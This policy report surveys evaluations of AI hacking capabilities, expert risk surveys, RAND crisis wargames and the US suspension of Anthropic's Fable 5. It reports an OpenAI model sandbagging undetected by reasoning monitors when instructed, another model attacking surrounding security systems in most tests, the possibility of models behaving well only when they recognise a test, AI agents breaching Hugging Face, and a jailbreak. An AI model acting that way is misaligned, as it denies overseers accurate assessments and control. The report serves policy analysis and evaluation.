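Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Independent tests were important because a company gains attention by calling its own product too dangerous to sell.

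The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

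Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 might have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate, because at 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

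The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. This failure was hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the range's office computers and never reached the industrial part. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official who had concluded from the April result that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks.

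The institute's estimates of the trend have had the same problem. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). The revision raises the growth rate from just under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one.

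### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, assesses these capabilities separately and reaches different conclusions about them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit capability and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% confidence interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed to comparisons in which the two models scored about the same, but Epoch AI explains that some of these used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

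Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding software flaws but that its predecessors were too, so the practical gain is unclear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The programming library curl is a useful check because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there, along with several false alarms.

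Somebody also has to check the model's findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes a false alarm rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos Preview and two other models. The rate fell as the company adapted the model to its own systems. An experienced team can do that, but a beginner may not know which findings to discard.

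In April, a government should have concluded that the immediate threat from Mythos Preview was mostly theft or misuse of its authorised users' access. The model was capable of doing harm, but those users were few and had strong reasons to use it to repair software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The argument is stronger for the trend than for the model itself, because less restricted models with the same skills would probably follow within a year.

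### Kimi K3, a weaker model that anyone can download

China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British testers evaluated the model together, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. The table compares their findings on The Last Ones with the earlier findings.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
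|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April test | 22 | 3 |
| Best American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so it was roughly five months behind on this exercise. It was further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Because the test covers only 41 flaws, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 7%.

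These scores understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with its American rivals. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already interpreted the Five Eyes warning of June as a sign that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking skills to friendly users.

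Officials can also find a threat in a low score. CAISI estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026). When CAISI found earlier DeepSeek models to be behind in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that their weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", as NIST reported. He was referring to the danger to users, since a model with poor security puts them at risk even if it is no good for attacking anyone else. He was also using the results to promote American products.

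### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Companies test their models first and write their own thresholds. OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, set a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

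On 7 August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra had done well enough in a few days of tests that OpenAI could no longer show it was below the threshold, but the tests had not shown it was above. The company still tightened the isolation of its test environments and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Acting despite the doubt made sense because an escaped hacking model could do far more harm than a needless pause of a few weeks.

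OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level, ending 25 days of doubt. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws it used were public, so Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered during the test. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

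OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, so "Critical" described what the model could do and was not a judgement that it should be withheld. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to talk it into forbidden hacking work, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once, although OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced skills.

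OpenAI chose which harm to test for, set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the safeguards sufficient. To its credit, it also reported a result that delayed its own product. But a government that relies on such a report is trusting the company at every stage.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers can regulate models according to the amount of computing used to train them, rather than relying on test results. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. This threshold is useful because developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, and the model's behaviour cannot affect the result.

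However, computing power is only a rough guide to capability. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given skill level by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year is well over the European threshold, but in two years a developer could train one with the same skill using about 3 × 10²⁴, well under it. Distillation can have the same effect more quickly.

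A training threshold also does not count the computing power used to run a model. The AI Security Institute let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its cyber ranges, and the results were still improving at that limit. A wealthy attacker could therefore get more from the model than the institute did, with no change to the training figure. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, so the threshold works best as a first filter for choosing which models to test properly.

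### What tests miss

Evaluators can only test models they have access to. CAISI could evaluate Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released it, and even then the way the company hosted the model limited which tests they could run. If the Chinese army has trained a model in secret, Washington must estimate its capability from chips, electricity use, recruitment and stolen information. The public Chinese models set a minimum for that estimate, but nobody outside knows how far above it the model's true capability is. Beijing faces the same problem with unreleased models in American laboratories.

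A model may also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score will then be too low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected by the software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is evidence that Astra can do this, but not that it does so on its own. The result still weakens any argument that a model must be harmless because it failed a capability test.

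Good behaviour during a test is similarly hard to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built imitation targets to see whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may well be safer, and OpenAI's other tests point the same way, but it could also have held back because it recognised the imitation targets as a trap.

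Governments can reduce these errors by testing several versions of a model, allowing large computing budgets and comparing test behaviour with records of ordinary use. They can also make the exercises more realistic. The AI Security Institute, for example, is planning ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack. These methods would not help governments assess a model that a rival keeps hidden.

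### Asking experts for probabilities

Even a perfect test would not give the probability of an attack, which depends on people as well as models. Some governments estimate such probabilities by asking experts, and researchers have begun to do the same for AI. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website The Strategist, describes a study that applied Britain's method for assessing national risks to Australia. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance estimated how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or $20 million in economic costs) within five years.

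The experts estimated a 40 to 50% chance that, over the five years, AI would cause at least moderate harm by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. That is about 10 to 13% a year if the risk is constant. For loss of control, they gave 10 to 20% over the same period. These figures are high, but the threshold for moderate harm is low enough that one expensive ransomware attack could meet it. The experts' estimate of severity is more worrying. If the wider access did cause harm, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year in Australia. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93% of them thought the government's precautions were inadequate.

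*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports an American survey of 111 specialists conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. Misuse by adversaries was ranked among the top three threats from advanced AI by 72% of respondents. Automated disinformation came second with 51%, although the intelligence agencies had almost stopped mentioning it in public.

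The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Among those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

At a constant yearly risk, 33% over ten years is about 18% over five, which falls within the Australian range for loss of control. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, because the Australian question required deaths or large costs and the American one asked only whether AI would escape human control. Some would say that has already happened. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so the answers do not reflect that event.

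Neither group was a random sample. More than 93% of the American respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who think AI is unimportant rarely choose that work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Expert estimates are most useful for ranking threats and exposing disagreements, and a minister should not treat 33% as a measurement. But a good expert can consider hostile groups, weak defences and slow governments together, which a benchmark cannot do.

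### The Hoover proposal

The respondents to the American survey agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, proposes that governments fill this gap by giving one or more institutions lead responsibility for continuously assessing AI threats, together with allies. The assessments would cover what the worst people and governments might do with the most advanced models, and the danger of losing control of a highly capable model.

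Under the proposal, the lead institution would do more than test companies' products. A hostile state might build models in a way that no Western company has tried, and such tests would give no warning of that. The institution would therefore experiment with dangerous uses itself, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous viruses. It could combine companies' models with secret intelligence and police data that the companies never see. It would also help design countermeasures, since the people who study a threat are usually best at working out how to stop it.

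Zelikow and colleagues think that companies "should not grade their own homework". They want evaluators to describe the risks, and elected governments to weigh those risks against the benefits and make the final decision. They take no position on whether AGI is near, but they want governments to know enough about the most advanced models to decide when extraordinary measures are necessary, especially if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

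A central institution could bring together information that is now scattered. The NSA has the classified benchmark, CAISI has the agreements with companies, and intelligence officers follow foreign laboratories. Someone has to combine what they know to judge whether a particular group could use a new Chinese model to get into American power stations.

The main danger of centralising the work is political pressure. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If a single institution had been responsible for every AI threat judgement, such a dispute could have distorted all of them. Working with allies gives some protection, because a British team that runs the same tests can notice if the American results look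 odd. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 is a small example of this cooperation.

The US government has so far adopted only parts of the proposal. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due around the start of February 2027. The British institute's findings on Mythos Preview needed revising after a month, so a single report will probably be out of date by the spring.

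## What officials chose in simulated crises

Governments have faced few AI emergencies, and test scores and experts' probability estimates don't show what ministers would do during an attack. Researchers therefore simulate such emergencies, with officials and analysts playing the ministers. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, which it calls "Day After AGI" exercises, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

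A session lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a fictional crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics otherwise much as they are today. The players ask questions, debate the options and recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again and reconsider their first recommendation.

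Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, expect AGI's effects to be too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through laws written in advance. They think American policy will more likely develop in response to particular crises, and they want to learn what officials would need to know and which tools and plans they would lack. Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is preparedness, not prediction, so the sessions are better at showing which facts a decision depends on than how likely a president is to make it.

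### Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but don't know who is responsible. A week later in the game, they confirm that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

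Four groups played the scenario over two months starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. In every group, the players' advice depended on who they thought was to blame.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
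| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

A president could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a rogue AI, so the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The deaths and damage were the same in all three cases, so knowing how much harm the attack had done did little to help the players decide what to do next.

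The evidence is weaker for the first two rows of the table than for the third. Every group learned in the second turn that the culprit was a rogue AI, so none had to decide how to respond to proof that China or a terrorist group was responsible. The groups discussed those cases only as possibilities, and a cabinet with proof might be more cautious about starting a war.

### Acting before the culprit is known

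Officials may have to act before they are sure who attacked them. Suppose they suspect either China or a rogue AI and score the total harm from each choice on an invented scale.

| Choice | Harm if China did it | Harm if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 10 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 30 | 30 |

The worst mistake here is to mobilise against China when it is innocent, because it risks war and drives away the partner that could help contain the AI. On these numbers, officials should mobilise only if they are more than 78% sure that China is responsible, and cooperate only if they are less than 40% sure. Between those figures, they should strengthen their defences and keep investigating.

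Waiting does more harm if the attacks continue. If the loss from waiting rises from 30 to 50, waiting is never the best choice, and officials should mobilise once they are more than 64% sure. The players reacted similarly, saying that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive.

Players in all four groups suggested spending more on rapid attribution of AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which requires more than knowing who owns the agent. The example suggests that better defences would reduce the need for rapid attribution, because a country that can withstand a second attack has more time to find out who carried out the first.

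Players were also too slow to attribute attacks in a scenario with a human culprit. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack quickly enough to respond. The propaganda worked more because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies than because it was convincing. The government would therefore still have had to deal with the public's grievances even if it had correctly blamed Beijing.

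### Steps that fit any culprit

The Robot Insurgency players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, actions that would make sense no matter who was to blame. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

These steps would still have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre cuts off its ordinary customers, and the players asked for estimates of the economic and social harm their emergency measures might cause. A rival might also interpret a sudden effort to protect military communications as preparation for war. But none requires a government to choose between fighting China and working with it.

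All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the United States could do so on a large scale. The players didn't know which machines or infrastructure were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies would have to help, including foreign ones, since many robots may be imported. Some players proposed building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. An attacker could also exploit a switch that lets the government stop every robot in the country.

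In the second turn, the players wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment and could destroy much of what the players were trying to save. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks the group would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed the public's role without reaching agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

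All four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the disruption. The back channel could serve both aims, since officials could use it to offer help and to issue warnings. Setting it up during the crisis would be much harder, because for the first week officials would see China as both a possible partner and a suspect.

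### What the rogue AI wanted

Once the players knew that no state was behind the attack, they wanted to understand the AI's motives and how to communicate with it. This is the intent part of Singer's formula, applied to a system's own behaviour. The AI's motives could change the response. If the agents were still pursuing a task someone had given them, the developer might be able to end the task or tell them it was finished. If they were gathering computing power, defenders would do better to cut off the data centres the agents were likely to try to use next.

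The players were interested in motives partly because the script withheld them. Real agents may leave more evidence. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, investigators could read many of the agents' messages and much of their reasoning, but only after OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. A victim without OpenAI's records would have been closer to the position of RAND's players.

Smith and colleagues report that players also wanted to be able to quickly capture and study copies of an AI model. They disagreed about whether the government should build this capability itself or rely on AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Relying on a company would be awkward if its own model had caused the crisis, because the company would be investigating itself. Players also asked for rules of engagement (instructions on when and how to use force) for an opponent that exists mainly in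 cyberspace.

### Who took part

Most of the players in Robot Insurgency were not officials. In the figures below, principals (who held top posts) and other government staff form one group, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere form another.

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
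| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only about a third of the players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth session, which was made up entirely of officials. The most useful evidence about officials is therefore the findings that held in all four groups. These include the dependence on attribution, the doubts about a large-scale shutdown and the wish to cooperate with China. The debate about civilians destroying robots is weaker evidence because it came up in only two groups.

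RAND's notetakers recorded both the tools players asked for and those the discussion implied they would need, and its analysts decided which judgements had mattered most. Other analysts might have chosen differently. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so the four runs were not exact repeats. A better test of how attribution affects players' advice would tell some groups in the second turn that China was responsible and others that a rogue AI was, then compare what they advised. Smith and colleagues plan a related change for future runs, in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly.

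A scripted attacker cannot adapt to the players' defences either. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China and chose its own moves. It first disrupted the contractors that carry supplies for the American military. While the American side defended a broad range of targets, the agent targeted undefended AI software for planning shipments and tried to corrupt the information behind military decisions. Some plans that seemed sensible in RAND's sessions might have failed against an opponent like this.

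### When the danger was a rival's lead

Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, simulates a crisis without an attack. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold that represents AGI and asks for direct government support.

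Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who did were more willing to speed up American development, even if this made relations with China less stable, and wanted to move faster than the government's normal procedures would allow. But the players could not verify the Chinese timetable or the company's claim, and they defined AGI in different ways. Those who thought of it as a sudden leap in power believed they had much less time to act.

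The officials also disagreed about whether China or AI itself was the greater danger. Those more worried about China wanted to hold back its progress or accelerate America's, while those more worried about AI would give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. All of them had seen the same intelligence, so their disagreement came from their existing views of the danger. A reliable way to judge whether AGI gives a lasting advantage might have narrowed the disagreement, but a more accurate estimate of China's spending would not have settled it.

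The same tension came up in games about the economy. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that players feared rapid adoption of AI would worsen unrest at home and slow adoption would mean losing ground to China, and that they found no easy answer.

### When the danger was a rival's tool

Players were more willing to take aggressive action in Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times. In the scenario, described in the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence discovers a Chinese AI system called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software. Flaws that had long given American spies access to Chinese networks begin to disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points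 to Beijing but is not conclusive. The attacker could also be an AI system outside its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before that access vanished. Some suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it", fearing a lasting shift in the balance of power. They were prepared to risk retaliation although they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

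The first sign of danger in this scenario is China repairing its own software. A country may do this without hostile intent, but the repairs also block American spying and make a counterattack harder. The players' reaction is a clear example of Jervis's security dilemma. It also resembles the reasoning behind preventive war, since a state that expects to lose an ability has a reason to use it now.

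In both Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, players at first did not know who had carried out the attacks. Players gave more aggressive advice in Cyber Surprise, probably partly because they had encountered a powerful Chinese system before the attacks began, so they had a suspect and a shrinking opportunity to act against it. The order in which officials receive information could affect a real crisis in the same way. But players risk nothing by recommending sabotage in a two-hour game, so their advice is poor evidence that a president would approve it, though it does show that the idea comes readily to people in this position.

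### When many actors wanted the same weapon

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions of a simulated crisis about proliferation. The 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

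The players debated whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The answer depends partly on whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological weapons, which they also debated. If AI mainly helps groups that already have laboratories and expertise, intelligence services know roughly whom to watch. If it lets new groups do what only experts could do before, there may be too many to watch, and limits on the models become more important.

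The officials gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would detect an outbreak whoever had caused it. They also wanted to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and strengthen intelligence work. Prioritizing surveillance makes sense when an outbreak may begin by accident or with a group that no government could deter. Earlier warning gives doctors and manufacturers more time to respond.

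Restricting models would also restrict legitimate biology research, so the players had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. A sudden pandemic makes the case for security especially vivid. A government setting rules in an ordinary year would face more pressure from researchers and companies, and might well choose looser limits than the players would.

### When governments lost their leverage over a company

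The players in RAND's American scenarios advised a government with powerful armed forces and the world's leading AI companies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members, so they are better evidence about officials than most of the Robot Insurgency runs.

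In the first turn, criminals use a frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out many cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, which gives ministers some influence over the company but also makes them hesitate to act against it, because doing so would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging an asset they have promoted. They also depend on the company's assessment of the risks because they have no reliable way to test the model themselves.

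In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. The officials can still put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they lose the leverage they had in the first turn because criminals no longer need FlowGPT. The officials discussed making critical infrastructure harder to attack, including by running simulated attacks on it. They also debated whether to share threat information only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

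In the script, the open-weight model matched FlowGPT's capabilities immediately. In reality, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so pressure on a leading developer could still allow time for repairs. The sessions are most relevant to what happens after that time has run out, or after a government has used it arguing with the company.

The European officials also lost time deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem. They recommended agreeing on thresholds beforehand and reviewing how exposed essential systems were. They wanted their own experts to test models, and thought governments could use public funding and contracts to make developers share more information. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general public alarm or silence. International negotiations were too slow to help during the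 crisis, so the officials wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly.

### The Canadian scenarios

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a full-day workshop on how AI might develop by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary of the workshop, describes scenarios that differ in how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

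| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
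| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | A threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building one |

In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios, the main danger is war between the holders if there are two controllable superintelligences, and rule by the holder if there is only one. They put one system and several in the same scenario if nobody can control them.

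The three variables do not include the holder's intentions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend institutional checks to prevent any chief executive, political leader or country from using a superintelligence for its own ends. These checks would not depend on guessing what a future holder will want, but someone would have to enforce them on a holder that might be stronger than everyone else. To reduce the risk of war, they suggest arms-control agreements and limits on AI in important military decisions. They would also consider rules that make sabotage and retaliation predictable, so that neither side escalates unexpectedly.

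The proposed response to superintelligence is international cooperation in all three cases, whereas RAND's players wanted to cooperate with China in some crises and confront it in others. The format may partly explain this difference, because people planning for 2030 were not responding to an attack or deciding how to punish a suspect. The think tank's AI programme also exists to advance international governance, and the summary draws on a background paper written before the workshop, so the table reflects more than the participants' choices. If the leading AI powers are unwilling to cooperate now, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. Canada could begin this work without waiting for the United States or China.

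## What has led governments to act, alone or together

In June 2026 American officials faced a decision much like the ones in RAND's exercises and made it in about a day. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model. The department's letter leaked and people on both sides talked to reporters, so outsiders can partly reconstruct why the government acted.

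### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted partners, who use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

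Relations with the security agencies were already strained. The administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Some news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over this, though a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan add that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

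The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

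By Anthropic's account, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The new licence requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including its American customers.

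Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it knew of only a narrow jailbreak, which it did not consider grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Applying that standard to every company, it said, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay that same month.

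On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, for organisations that run critical infrastructure, while the public version remained unavailable.

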